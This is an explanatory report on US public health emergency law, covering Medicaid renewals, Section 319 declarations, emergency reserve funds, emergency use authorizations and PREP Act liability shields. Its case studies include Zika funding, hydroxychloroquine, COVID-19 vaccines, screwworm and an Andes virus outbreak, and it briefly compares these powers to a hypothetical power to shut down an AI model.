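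Enrollment in Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program rose from 71 million in February 2020 to a record 94 million in April 2023, according to Tolbert and Corallo's (2024) analysis for the health research organization KFF, *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes at the End*. Part of the rise came from people who joined when the economy shrank and stayed on even if their circumstances changed. Several states had also widened eligibility.

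States then reviewed everyone on the program. More than 25 million people lost coverage and more than 56 million kept it. The Biden administration had predicted that about 15 million would lose coverage, nearly half of them for procedural reasons such as an incomplete form, according to Fortune (2024). In fact, 69 percent of the removals were procedural. Many of these people may still have qualified, because a state could remove someone for not answering a letter sent to an old address.

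Ordinary turnover accounts for a large part of the 25 million people who lost Medicaid coverage. Fortune reports that 1 million to 1.5 million people left Medicaid every month before the pandemic. At that rate, 15 million to 22.5 million would have left over the 15 months from April 2023 to June 2024. Enrollment fell by only 13 million, to 81 million in May 2024, because other people joined and some of those who had lost coverage presumably returned.

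The results also varied widely between states. Montana removed 57 percent of the people whose cases it completed, while North Carolina removed 12 percent. All states faced the same federal deadline, so the difference came largely from their own rules and computer systems. Ending the emergency more gradually would not have fixed a state system that could not confirm who still qualified.

By July 2026 enrollment had fallen to 72.9 million, only 2 percent higher than before the pandemic, according to KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*. The end of the emergency rule cannot account for the whole decline, because Medicaid lost 5.1 million enrollees between July 2025 and July 2026, long after most states had finished their reviews.

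### Coercive powers come from other laws

The federal COVID-19 declarations did not close schools, require masks or order people to stay at home. Governors and local officials issued most of the orders that people remember, under state and local law. The Office of Management and Budget said in a 2023 statement that the declarations required no masks or vaccines and did not restrict schools or businesses. The office was defending the declarations and had a reason to play down their burden, but the list of powers supports its claim.

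The federal quarantine power comes from Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act and does not require a Section 319 declaration. ASPR lists isolation and quarantine among the actions the Secretary can take without one. Section 361 lets federal health officials make and enforce regulations to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. Officials can detain people only for diseases that the President has listed in an executive order. The courts have had to decide how much authority the rest of the section grants.

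Congress thus controls quarantine differently from emergency aid. To detain a traveler, an official has to show that the person may have a particular listed disease, and a general finding of emergency would not be enough. A power to shut down a dangerous AI model would be closer to quarantine than to anything on the Section 319 list, because it would force a particular company to stop what it was doing.

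On ASPR's reading of Section 319, the Secretary can spend money and organize help more freely during an emergency, but he needs another law to compel anyone to do anything. The section allows him to "take such action as may be appropriate", which could in theory include orders to the public. But the examples that follow in the U.S. Code are grants, awards for expenses, contracts and investigations, and ASPR maintains that he must act "consistent with his other statutory authorities".

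The compulsory duties that do depend on a declaration mostly concern information. If the Secretary determines that he needs to know about possible shortages of a medical device, its manufacturer must tell him about any interruption in production likely to disrupt supply. Congress added a larger duty in March 2020, when it required every laboratory that tested for COVID-19 to report each result to the Secretary until the emergency ended. That was a sensible use of the declaration, because the government needed the results while it managed the outbreak. But the duty would end with the emergency even if officials still wanted the data.

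A declaration can also determine how long a coercive measure lasts, even when the authority for the measure comes from elsewhere. Under Title 42, border officials turned migrants away during the pandemic on public health grounds. The CDC issued the Title 42 order under a separate provision of the Public Health Service Act but wrote it to expire with the COVID-19 declaration. By January 2023 the Biden administration wanted to end the policy, but court orders prevented it. Its budget office still opposed the House bill to end the public health emergency, partly because the bill would have lifted Title 42 immediately, before the government had prepared for more arrivals at the border.

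## What can a declaration do without money?

A declaration can relax rules without new money, but it cannot pay for tests, vaccines or mosquito control. Congress created the Public Health Emergency Fund for such costs, and Section 319 lets the HHS Secretary spend it in a declared emergency. In spring 2026 the fund held $56,508, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). HHS paid roughly $315 a vial for mpox vaccine in 2022, so the fund would buy about 180 vials at that price.

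### Why the fund is empty

Congress normally authorizes spending on a program in one law and appropriates the money in another. It has mostly authorized money for the Public Health Emergency Fund, which it created in 1983, without appropriating it. From 1988 to 2000, the law authorized enough for the fund to start each year with $45 million, but Congress never built up that reserve and added money only in response to particular threats (Lister 2007, *The Public Health and Medical Response to Disasters*).

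GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists only two appropriations to the Public Health Emergency Fund, in 1987 and 1993. HHS last used the fund for the 1993 outbreak of hantavirus, which causes severe lung disease and spreads to people mainly from rodents.

In 2000 Congress replaced the fund's $45 million target with "such sums as may be necessary", which did not require Congress to provide any money. HHS therefore had no money in the fund when it declared emergencies after September 11, Hurricane Katrina and Hurricane Rita. Lister cites the official notice of the September 11 declaration.

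The Secretary may use the fund to award grants, support vaccine research and disease surveillance, and deploy medical teams, but ASPR says this applies only "when funds are appropriated". By June 2023 the balance was about $57,000, which officials told GAO was too little to be useful.

Several attempts to get Congress to refill the fund have failed. A House bill in the 2019–2020 Congress would have put in $5 billion. A Senate bill in the next Congress would have provided money automatically whenever the Secretary declared an emergency over an outbreak, a bioterrorist attack or a disaster. The Biden administration asked for $50 million in HHS's budget request for fiscal year 2024, *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund*.

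### Zika in dollars and days

Zika is a virus that spreads mainly through mosquito bites and can cause severe birth defects if a woman catches it during pregnancy. On 22 February 2016 the Obama administration asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight it. About $1.5 billion was for HHS and the rest for the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The table shows how the funding progressed, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding*.

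| Day | Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 February | The administration requests $1.9 billion |
| 44 | 6 April | The administration redirects $589 million from other work, including $510 million from Ebola |
| 86 | 18 May | The House passes a bill for $622 million, with equal cuts elsewhere |
| 87 | 19 May | The Senate passes a bill for $1.1 billion |
| 127 | 28 June | A compromise bill for $1.1 billion fails to advance in the Senate |
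| 143 | 14 July | The compromise fails again, and the Senate leaves for seven weeks |
| 171 | 11 August | HHS redirects another $81 million |
| 197 | 6 September | The compromise fails a third time |
| 220 | 29 September | President Obama signs a law that provides $1.1 billion |

HHS declared Zika an emergency on 12 August, day 172. The declaration gave the Secretary access to an almost empty fund, and the new money took another 48 days.

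In the early argument over Zika funding, House Republicans wanted the administration to use the $2.7 billion still unspent from the large sums Congress had provided for Ebola in December 2014, according to Medical Xpress' *New appeals for Zika funds amid resistance in US Congress* (2016). The administration did redirect some of it in April, paying for field staff, testing, mosquito control and early vaccine work, though $80 million went to CDC's continuing work on Ebola.

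To deal with the current emergency, HHS redirected $44 million from grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies, which weakened preparations for the next one. Congress later restored the money.

The last three months of delay in Zika funding came from disagreement over conditions and had little to do with the amount. House and Senate negotiators had settled on $1.1 billion by 22 June, and the final law provided the same total, with the same split between HHS and the foreign affairs agencies. The June version restricted some of the money to public health departments, hospitals and public health plans, and critics feared that this would exclude clinics affiliated with Planned Parenthood. It also took back $543 million that Congress had set aside for health insurance exchanges in US territories. In late September some senators held out for help with the contaminated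 water in Flint, Michigan.

By 28 September, Zika had infected 23,135 people in US states and territories, according to Fortune (2016). HHS officials told GAO that their work on vaccines, tests and blood safety was delayed until the new money arrived. CDC could not find federal money for materials to warn pregnant women in Puerto Rico and eventually relied on private donations.

Some members of Congress countered in July that agencies had not yet committed much of the money from April. Both complaints could be right, because an agency can run short of money for one purpose while still having some for another. It is unclear how many infections earlier funding would have prevented.

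Congress can also act much faster than it did on Zika. In 2009 it provided money for H1N1 flu 55 days after the administration's first request. HHS officials say that preparing a request can take two or three months, but the administration sent its first H1N1 request to Congress four days after the Secretary declared an emergency. This suggests that emergency funding is unpredictable and doesn't always take the seven months it took for Zika.

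### The funds that do hold money

The federal government has two larger reserves that can pay for health emergencies. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, runs the Disaster Relief Fund, and CDC runs the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund.

| Fund | What opens it | Money | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Emergency Fund | A Section 319 declaration, or significant potential for an emergency | $56,508 in spring 2026 | None since the 1993 hantavirus outbreak |
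| CDC's reserve fund | A Section 319 declaration, or a finding that an infectious disease emergency may be imminent | $527.9 million in June 2026 | $211 million by May 2023, for COVID-19, Ebola and mpox |
| Disaster Relief Fund | A Stafford Act declaration by the President | Billions of dollars; Congress added $6 billion in June 2006 alone | Mostly storms and other disasters, including health work after Hurricanes Katrina and Maria |

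HHS cannot draw directly on the Disaster Relief Fund, but FEMA can assign it a task and reimburse the cost from the fund. According to Lister, FEMA paid this way after Hurricane Katrina for mosquito control, health monitoring, and checks on food and water. Money in the fund does not expire, but Congress generally has to add more each year to cover the worst disasters.

The fund's main weakness for public health is that it requires a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act, which Congress wrote mainly for physical disasters. HHS got no Stafford Act money for H1N1 in 2009, Ebola in 2014 or Zika in 2016. But during COVID-19, Trump eventually approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states.

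Congress created the CDC fund in 2018, after those three epidemics. The threshold for using it without a declaration is lower, but the expected emergency must be one that could affect national security or the health and security of Americans.

By 2023, CDC had used the fund for three diseases, all of which first qualified under this lower threshold. The Secretary opened the fund for COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, nine days before declaring an emergency, and for mpox on 17 June 2022, 48 days before the declaration. The fund was also opened in February 2021 for Ebola outbreaks in Africa, for which HHS never declared an emergency in the United States.

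Officials often need money to find out how serious a threat is, so it makes sense to release money on weaker evidence than a declaration requires. An order to suspend an AI model might cost the government little, but the government would first need people and computers to test the model. A fund that opened only after a finding of danger could not pay for them.

The CDC fund is meant for the first weeks of a response. CDC spent $104.4 million from it on airport screening, quarantine, laboratory equipment and similar needs for COVID-19. That was almost exactly what the fund would have held without the $600 million that Congress added after the pandemic began. CDC's direct appropriations for COVID-19 eventually reached $25.2 billion, about 240 times what it spent from the fund.

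Officials can also be too careful with a reserve. GAO reports that CDC generally used the fund only when it had no other option, partly to save money for future threats. In 2022 HHS bought more than 1.5 million vials of mpox vaccine with $472 million from two other programs, which pay for medical products against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. HHS took this money from other emergency preparations even though the CDC fund still had $603 million at the end of that fiscal year and the law seems to have allowed CDC to transfer some of it for the vaccine.

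### Should Congress provide the money in advance?

HHS officials told GAO that CDC's standing fund let them respond faster to Ebola in 2021 than they had to Zika, and helped contain it before it required a much larger response. CDC had spent $29.3 million from the fund on Ebola by May 2023, compared with the $1.77 billion Congress gave it for the 2014–2015 epidemic. If the early money reduced the chance of another epidemic on that scale by even a small amount, it was well spent. But the officials work for the department that receives the money, and the 2021 outbreaks might have stayed small without it.

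A standing fund can also be spent when legislators are away, as the Senate was for seven weeks during the Zika outbreak. Minnesota has had an account for public health responses since 2017, and its health commissioner can use it when the legislature is not in session. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, the state moved $78.7 million into the account over eight years, and $7.8 million was left in July 2025.

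The first argument against standing funds is that voting on each emergency lets Congress decide how much to spend and on what terms. In 2016 the administration asked for broad power to move the Zika money between agencies, and for special hiring powers that would not be limited to Zika. Congress instead required HHS to submit a spending plan within 30 days and update it every 60 days, and it set aside money for auditors. Members could not have bargained over those terms if the money had already been in a fund.

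However, Congress can write similar conditions into a standing fund. CDC must notify the appropriations committees before it uses its reserve, send them a detailed plan within 15 days, and update the plan every 90 days. Congress gets information but no vote on each use, which seems reasonable for a fund of this size. It would have been less reasonable under the failed Senate bill that tied automatic funding to a declaration, because the Secretary could have released the money by signing a one-sentence determination.

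Another objection is that people will want to spend unused money on other things. House Republicans made a version of this argument in 2016, when they opposed new money for Zika while the Ebola money was still available. They were objecting to one request, not to reserves in general, but any large balance invites the same response. Congress also sometimes takes money back, as it did in a 2023 budget law that canceled an estimated $1.5 billion of CDC's funding from the COVID-19 relief laws, according to the Congressional Research Service.

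The Ebola money is also a good argument for a reserve. It supplied most of the funds the administration redirected to Zika in April 2016, and Congress provided no new money for another 176 days. The Ebola money served as a standing fund by accident, and officials lost time checking whether they could legally use it for a different disease.

The main proposal in 2026 is to stop adding money to the CDC fund. Congress gave the fund $25 million for fiscal year 2026, but the Trump administration's request for 2027 includes no new money for it, according to CDC. There seems to be no current proposal to refill the Public Health Emergency Fund.

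The CDC fund could last a few years without new money. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, put the amount available in June at $527.9 million, after allowing for $22.8 million in transfers to other accounts. About $45 million a year has left the fund since it began in late 2018, and at that rate the balance would cover more than eleven years. But a single large outbreak could use up most of it. Congress gave CDC $394 million for Zika in 2016, about three-quarters of the June balance.

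## How does an emergency use authorization come about?

An emergency use authorization (EUA) requires three decisions, which three different officials can make. One official determines that a threat exists or may be coming. The HHS Secretary declares that the threat justifies emergency use of a type of product, such as tests or vaccines. The FDA then decides whether a particular product qualifies. Without an EUA, a company can generally sell a drug, vaccine or medical device only if the FDA has approved, cleared or licensed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA’s Related Authorities* (2018).

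### The chain of decisions

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* sets out the steps:

1. An official makes one of four determinations about a threat.
   - The Secretary of Homeland Security finds a domestic emergency, or significant potential for one, with a heightened risk of attack by a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent.
   - The Secretary of Defense finds a military emergency, or significant potential for one, with a heightened risk of attack on US forces. The attack may involve one of those agents or anything else that poses an imminent, life-threatening and specific risk to the forces.
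   - The HHS Secretary finds a public health emergency, or significant potential for one, that involves such an agent or a disease it may have caused. The emergency must affect national security or the health of Americans abroad, or have significant potential to do so.
   - The Secretary of Homeland Security identifies a material threat, under a law meant mainly for buying drugs and vaccines before an attack.
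2. The HHS Secretary declares that circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product. He must promptly publish the determination and the declaration in the Federal Register.
3. The FDA may authorize a particular product if it reaches four conclusions.
   - The agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition.
   - On all the available evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
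   - The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
   - No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.
4. The FDA sets conditions, such as what doctors must tell patients.
5. The FDA reviews the authorization periodically. It may revise or revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria, or for other reasons of public health or safety.
6. If the FDA does not revoke the authorization, it lasts until the Secretary's declaration ends. The Secretary must give advance notice before he ends a declaration.

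For example, on 15 July 2026 the Secretary of Defense, now known as the Secretary of War, determined that US forces faced a heightened risk of attacks that could leave casualties in severe pain. On 31 August HHS Secretary Kennedy declared that this justified emergency use of certain painkillers, according to HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026). The threats in the determination included guns and explosives, which would not have counted before Congress widened the military route in 2017. The same amendment gave the HHS Secretary 45 days to decide whether to act on a military determination, while the other three routes have no deadline. In this case the 45th day was a Saturday, and Kennedy's declaration took effect the following Monday.

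Congress also gave the HHS Secretary the power to authorize products, though the FDA Commissioner exercises it by delegation. The Secretary therefore has legal authority over every step of the public health route. The main checks on the Secretary are the work of the FDA's scientists and a duty to consult the heads of ASPR, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, but only as far as is "feasible and appropriate".

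FDA (2021) describes the decision to issue an EUA as discretionary, so the agency can turn down a product that meets every criterion. The statute also gives the government no power to make anyone produce or use an authorized product. The only duty falls on the sole maker of an unapproved product, which must tell the government if it does not plan to act on the authorization.

### No Section 319 declaration required

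FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* notes that an EUA does not depend on a Section 319 declaration, but the public health route once required one. Congress created EUAs in November 2003 only for military emergencies, then extended them to domestic and public health emergencies in July 2004. In March 2013, it dropped the Section 319 requirement, allowed the HHS Secretary to act on a significant potential for an emergency, and added the material threat route. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization* says the FDA can now issue an EUA "before the emergency occurs".

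HHS used the new power within six weeks, making a determination on 19 April 2013 about H7N9, a strain of bird flu. On 29 May it made another about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. The FDA lists both as potential emergencies, and both determinations led to EUAs for laboratory tests. The need for tests is the best argument for acting early, since doctors need them to find out whether an outbreak has begun.

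The 2013 law also removed the one-year limit on EUA declarations. Unlike a Section 319 declaration, an EUA declaration now continues until someone ends it, even though the finding it requires has a lower threshold. For example, the 2013 H7N9 declaration still supports flu tests. In July 2024 the Secretary broadened the determination behind it to cover other influenza A viruses that could cause a pandemic.

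For COVID-19, Secretary Azar made a separate EUA determination on 4 February 2020, four days after his Section 319 determination. HHS's notice in the Federal Register (2020) called the February determination a finding that there "is" a public health emergency, while its *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying Authorizations Pursuant to Section 564*, which Azar issued that March, called it a finding of significant potential for one. The difference had no legal effect, because either finding is enough.

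The Section 319 emergency for COVID-19 was due to end on 11 May 2023. In March, HHS amended the EUA determination to cover an emergency "or significant potential" for one, presumably so that the determination would remain accurate after that date. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* stated that existing authorizations would stay in effect and that the agency could still issue new ones.

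### How low is the bar?

To get ordinary approval for a drug, a company must provide substantial evidence that it works, normally from well-controlled clinical trials. For an EUA, the FDA need only reasonably believe that the product "may be effective". It must consider data from controlled trials "if available", so it can authorize a product that has never been tested in one. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), a short history from the Food and Drug Law Institute, also contrasts the EUA test with the FDA's strict ordinary standard.

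When evidence is scarce, the requirement that benefits outweigh risks makes authorization only slightly harder, because the FDA may count potential benefits as well as known ones. The rule on alternatives can be stricter. If an approved treatment works and hospitals can get it, the FDA cannot authorize an unproven one, even if it looks promising.

Congress requires the FDA to publish each authorization with its reasons, and the authorization must assess the available evidence as far as the emergency allows. The HHS Secretary doesn't have to explain his determination that a threat exists. He must publish it, but it can be as short as the one-sentence findings that Secretaries make under Section 319.

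The conditions on an authorization partly make up for weak evidence. As far as practicable, the FDA must ensure that doctors and patients learn what is and isn't known about an unapproved product, and that patients may refuse it. The agency must also arrange for side effects to be reported, and may restrict who can distribute or administer the product. For a new use of a drug already on the market, this reporting is optional. If an authorization lasts more than a year, the government must tell the company in writing what is preventing ordinary approval and what both should do about it.

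### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is a malaria drug that doctors also use for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA authorized it and a related drug, chloroquine, for COVID-19 on 28 March 2020, one day after Azar declared that circumstances justified the emergency use of drugs. The FDA issued the authorization to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of HHS that funds new countermeasures. By then, President Trump had been promoting hydroxychloroquine in public for more than a week.

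The evidence was mainly laboratory studies and reports on small numbers of patients. It did not include a large randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. The FDA authorized only drugs from the national stockpile, and only for hospitalized adults and older adolescents who could not join a clinical trial.

In early June researchers on RECOVERY, a large British trial, reported that they had compared about 1,500 hospital patients who received hydroxychloroquine with about 3,100 who received usual care. Roughly a quarter of each group died within 28 days, and the death rate was slightly higher among those who took the drug. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it. It concluded that the drugs were unlikely to be effective and that their possible benefits no longer outweighed their risks, which included serious heart problems.

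The FDA could fairly claim that the system had worked. Patients were dying in March, no approved treatment existed, and the law required the agency to consider only whether the drug might help. The agency changed its mind within days of getting better evidence.

But the authorization had not produced that evidence. Without the British researchers' trial, the FDA might have left the authorization in place much longer. It also did less for patients than it seemed to, because doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, and many were already prescribing hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. Its main practical effect was to release the stockpile. The public also learned from it that the government thought the drug might work, and the FDA could not fully undo that by revoking the authorization.

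A provisional finding can also be reasonable at first and become wrong later. The FDA authorized bamlanivimab, an antibody treatment for COVID-19, in November 2020, but new variants became resistant to it. On 16 April 2021 the agency revoked the authorization to use it on its own, according to Azizi Search's *Emergency use authorization*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. A review at a fixed date could have come too early or too late for either drug, so the power to revoke at any time was more useful than an expiry date would have been.

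### The first vaccines

The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines under the same declaration and statutory wording, but it asked for far more evidence. In June 2020 it advised developers that a vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective in a trial against a placebo. If 100 people in the placebo group fell ill, for example, no more than 50 should fall ill in a vaccine group of the same size.

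A small trial could produce that result by luck, so the FDA also required the lower end of the plausible range for the vaccine's effectiveness to be above 30 percent. In October, it asked companies seeking an EUA to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose.

Pfizer and its partner BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and gave half of them the vaccine and half a placebo. In the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had caught COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine's effectiveness was roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Moderna's trial had about 30,000 participants, with 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, which gives 94 percent.

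After a committee of outside advisers voted in favor of Pfizer's vaccine, the FDA authorized it on 11 December 2020. It authorized Moderna's a week later, according to the Federal Register (2025). Hydroxychloroquine's authorization had come one day after the declaration that led to it, while Pfizer's came 259 days after the same declaration.

The FDA had good reason to treat the products differently. Hydroxychloroquine was for seriously ill people, while the government hoped to vaccinate most of the population, including many healthy people who might never have caught the virus. But the FDA itself chose the higher standard for vaccines. Its guidance did not legally bind it, and a more hurried Commissioner could have argued that a much weaker vaccine met the statute's "may be effective" standard. That low standard lets the agency adapt its requirements to each product, but it also leaves the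 agency to judge when to require stronger evidence.

Even these trials could miss rare side effects. Pfizer's vaccine group had about 22,000 people, so a side effect that affected one person in 50,000 would probably not have appeared. Myocarditis, a rare inflammation of the heart that mostly affected young men, became apparent only in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccines. The duty to report side effects was therefore an important part of the authorization.

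An authorization can also make it harder to gather more evidence. Once the COVID-19 vaccines were available, it was difficult to justify leaving trial volunteers on a placebo, so the companies offered them the vaccine. This was fair to the volunteers, but it ended most of the long-term comparison between the vaccine and placebo groups. The FDA still had enough data to give Pfizer's vaccine ordinary approval in August 2021 for people aged 16 and over.

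The FDA revoked the EUAs for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines on 27 August 2025. On the same day, Kennedy announced marketing authorizations for people at higher risk, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for people who work on health regulation. The minimum ages were six months for Moderna's vaccine, five years for Pfizer's and 12 years for Novavax's.

### Screwworm: a finding about potential alone

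The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals and, in rare cases, people. On 18 August 2025, as the fly spread north towards the United States, Kennedy made an EUA determination about it. He found "a significant potential for a public health emergency", rather than an existing one, and found that such an emergency had significant potential to affect national security or the health of Americans abroad.

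At the time of the determination, the US Department of Agriculture had not detected the parasite in any animal in the country, according to *US steps up response to screwworm threat* in the American Veterinary Medical Association's AVMA News. In its announcement, the FDA said the risk to human health in the United States "remains very low" and gave the threat to animals and the food supply as the reason to act.

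Kennedy's evidence is hard to judge. HHS's *Declaration of Emergency Pursuant to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2025) mentions "information currently available" about the parasite but does not describe that information. It also does not estimate how likely the parasite was to arrive or how many people it might harm. The FDA Commissioner, whose agency would gain the power to authorize drugs, had asked for the declaration.

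The statute is broad enough to treat a livestock parasite as a potential public health emergency, though this seems a stretch when the risk to people is very low. Congress clearly expected the FDA to authorize drugs for animals, because in 2016 it added a rule on continued treatment by a veterinarian after an EUA ends. A serious threat to the food supply could also affect national security, but the notice does not make that argument.

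The practical case for the finding is stronger. The FDA had approved no drugs for screwworm, and assessing drugs takes time. On 27 April 2026, eight months after the declaration, the agency authorized Negasunt Powder for cattle, pigs, horses and several other animals, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Approves Emergency Drugs to Fight Screwworm*. If Kennedy had waited for an outbreak, farmers could have faced some of that delay while their animals were infested.

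The finding would also have done little harm if the parasite had never arrived. It applied only to animal drugs, and the FDA still had to assess each drug before anyone could use it. The same reasoning would not justify an order to shut down an AI model based only on the potential for an emergency, unless a second body had to examine that model before the order took effect.

### How HHS is ending the COVID-19 declarations

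HHS kept its COVID-19 EUA declarations in force for more than three years after the Section 319 emergency expired in May 2023. Kennedy claimed to have ended the COVID-19 emergency when he announced the vaccine decisions in August 2025, but all four declarations were still in effect. On 29 June 2026, he determined that the circumstances justifying them no longer existed.

The table shows when each declaration began and when it will end.

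| Products | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for the virus | 4 February 2020 | 26 December 2026 |
| Respirators, a type of protective mask | 2 March 2020 | 26 December 2026 |
| Other medical devices | 24 March 2020 | 26 December 2026 |
| Drugs and biological products | 27 March 2020 | 29 June 2027 |

The end dates come from two notices that the Federal Register (2026) published on 2 July. Device makers got 180 days' notice (Rural Health Information Hub, *Emergency Use Authorization*, 2026), and makers of drugs and biological products got a year (Rural Health Information Hub, *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products*, 2026).

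HHS concluded that patients and hospitals had come to rely less on products with emergency authorizations, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy. The department encouraged companies and health care providers to move to products with ordinary approval. Reduced reliance is a reasonable ground for ending the declarations, but it came about gradually. Kennedy did not explain in his finding why the circumstances had ceased to exist in June 2026 rather than a year or two earlier.

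Before the 2013 change, a Secretary had to renew each declaration every year. The FDA must still review its authorizations "periodically", but the statute does not specify how often. Removing the annual expiry date helps companies that are spending money on emergency products, but it also lets a Secretary leave a declaration in place for years without having to defend it.

The notice period makes the end more orderly than under Section 319, which lets a Secretary end an emergency without warning. Congress required the period to be long enough for companies to recall unapproved products or deal with out-of-date labels. A patient already taking an unapproved product may continue after the authorization ends if their doctor considers it necessary.

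The FDA has approved Paxlovid, an antiviral pill, for certain adults, but its use in adolescents still depends on an EUA, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*. If the agency does not approve it for adolescents by 29 June 2027, doctors will be able to give it to them only as an unapproved use. Companies' legal protection will last longer than the authorizations, because HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended the separate COVID-19 liability declaration to the end of 2029.

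## How does the PREP Act shield companies from lawsuits?

The PREP Act lets the HHS Secretary shield suppliers of a medical product used against a health threat from nearly all lawsuits over harm the product causes. An emergency use authorization allows doctors to use a product before the evidence is complete, and someone has to bear the cost if it injures a patient. Congress decided in December 2005 that the company should not have to pay unless it engaged in deliberate wrongdoing. A government program compensates some injured people instead.

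### What the Secretary decides

Once the Secretary has found an emergency, or a credible risk of a future one, he may publish a declaration that recommends certain activities, such as making or administering a drug, and puts the protection into effect for them. For each product, the U.S. Code requires him to specify:

- the disease or threat that the product is for
- the period of protection
- the population that may receive the product
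- the geographic area
- whether protection depends on how people obtain the product.

The statute protects manufacturers, distributors, the people who plan and run programs to give out the product, the health professionals who administer it, and the federal government. It defines "manufacturer" to include suppliers of parts and research tools. The Secretary can extend protection to other people who administer the product, such as volunteers.

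The Secretary of Health and Human Services can grant immunity only for certain products. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* lists four kinds that qualify: products for a pandemic or epidemic, "security countermeasures" (mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents), products with an emergency use authorization (EUA), and certain respirators. A pandemic product can qualify while still experimental if the FDA has allowed research on it.

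The only factor the Secretary must consider is how desirable it is to encourage the product's development, supply and use. He does not have to consider how many people it might injure, or whether companies would supply it without protection. He must send Congress a report on his reasons within 30 days of each declaration or amendment, which is a fuller explanation than Section 319 requires. Courts cannot review his decision.

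The law sets no limit on how long a declaration can last. The Secretary can amend a declaration at any time but cannot withdraw protection for doses people have already taken. This makes the promise of protection more credible to companies, which could otherwise lose it after shipping a product.

### What counts as willful misconduct

The protection covers claims for death, physical and mental injury, fear of injury, and damage to property or business. It applies to every stage from design to administration. HHS interprets it to bar claims that a manufacturer was negligent in creating a vaccine or that a doctor negligently prescribed the wrong dose.

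The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The person or company must have acted:

1. intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose,
2. knowingly without legal or factual justification, and
3. in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit.

An injured person has to prove all three. Congress specified that this is a stricter test than negligence or recklessness. For example, a manufacturer that skipped a safety check to ship a drug sooner might be reckless, but a court could easily find that it had no wrongful purpose.

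Procedural rules make these cases even harder to win. The injured person must sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and file a sworn statement from a doctor who did not treat them. They need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases. They must also describe each act of misconduct in detail before they can demand documents from the company, even though those documents may be the only record of what the company knew.

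Manufacturers and distributors have a further defense if federal health or drug law regulates what they did. Their conduct then counts as willful misconduct only if the government has taken enforcement action over it and obtained a remedy, such as a conviction or a recall. A patient's case may therefore depend on enforcement by the same government that recommended the product.

### Compensation without a lawsuit

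People with serious injuries can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), run by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of HHS. It can cover medical care and lost income and pay the survivors of people who died. Applicants do not have to show that anyone was at fault, which is an advantage over a lawsuit.

They do have to show that the product directly caused the injury, through "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence". They must also file within a year of receiving the product, according to GAO's *COVID-19*. The law requires the Secretary to create a table of injuries that HRSA will presume a product caused if symptoms appear within a set time. The Secretary may list an injury only if the evidence meets the same standard.

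An injured person must normally apply to the program before suing. If HRSA has not decided after 240 days, the person may sue for willful misconduct. Under the U.S. Code, a person HRSA finds eligible must choose between the compensation and a lawsuit.

### Andes virus: a shield for one drug

Secretary Kennedy used the PREP Act narrowly in May 2026, after an outbreak on the cruise ship M/V Hondius. The ship had left Argentina on 1 April with 147 people aboard. On 2 May the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of severe respiratory illness among them, and on 6 May it confirmed the cause as Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread from person to person. By 8 May the WHO had reported six confirmed cases, two suspected cases and three deaths. The US government brought 18 passengers home on 10 and 11 May.

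In his declaration, which became public on 22 May, Kennedy found that the virus and the lung disease it causes posed "a credible risk of a future public health emergency", not that an emergency existed. His notice in the Federal Register set out evidence on both sides. The virus usually spreads only through close contact, and the rodents that carry it have not been found in the United States. But symptoms can take up to 42 days to appear, about 38 percent of patients with severe respiratory symptoms die, and the FDA had approved no treatment or vaccine.

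Kennedy did not estimate how likely an emergency was, but he stated facts that readers could check his conclusion against, which he had not done in his one-sentence determination for Hawaii a month earlier.

The declaration covered only one drug, favipiravir. Japan has conditionally approved the antiviral for influenza, and UCLA researchers found that it inhibits Andes virus in human cells, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to shield drugmakers pursuing hantavirus treatments*. A result in cells is weak evidence that a drug will help patients, so a company that supplied favipiravir would have been taking a risk.

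| Term | What Kennedy specified |
|---|---|
| Activities | Making, testing, developing, distributing and voluntarily using the drug |
| Persons protected | Manufacturers, distributors, program planners, health professionals and the federal government |
| Product | Favipiravir |
| Threat | Hantavirus pulmonary syndrome caused by Andes virus |
| Population | People possibly exposed on the ship, and their close contacts, at any age |
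| Area | No geographic limit |
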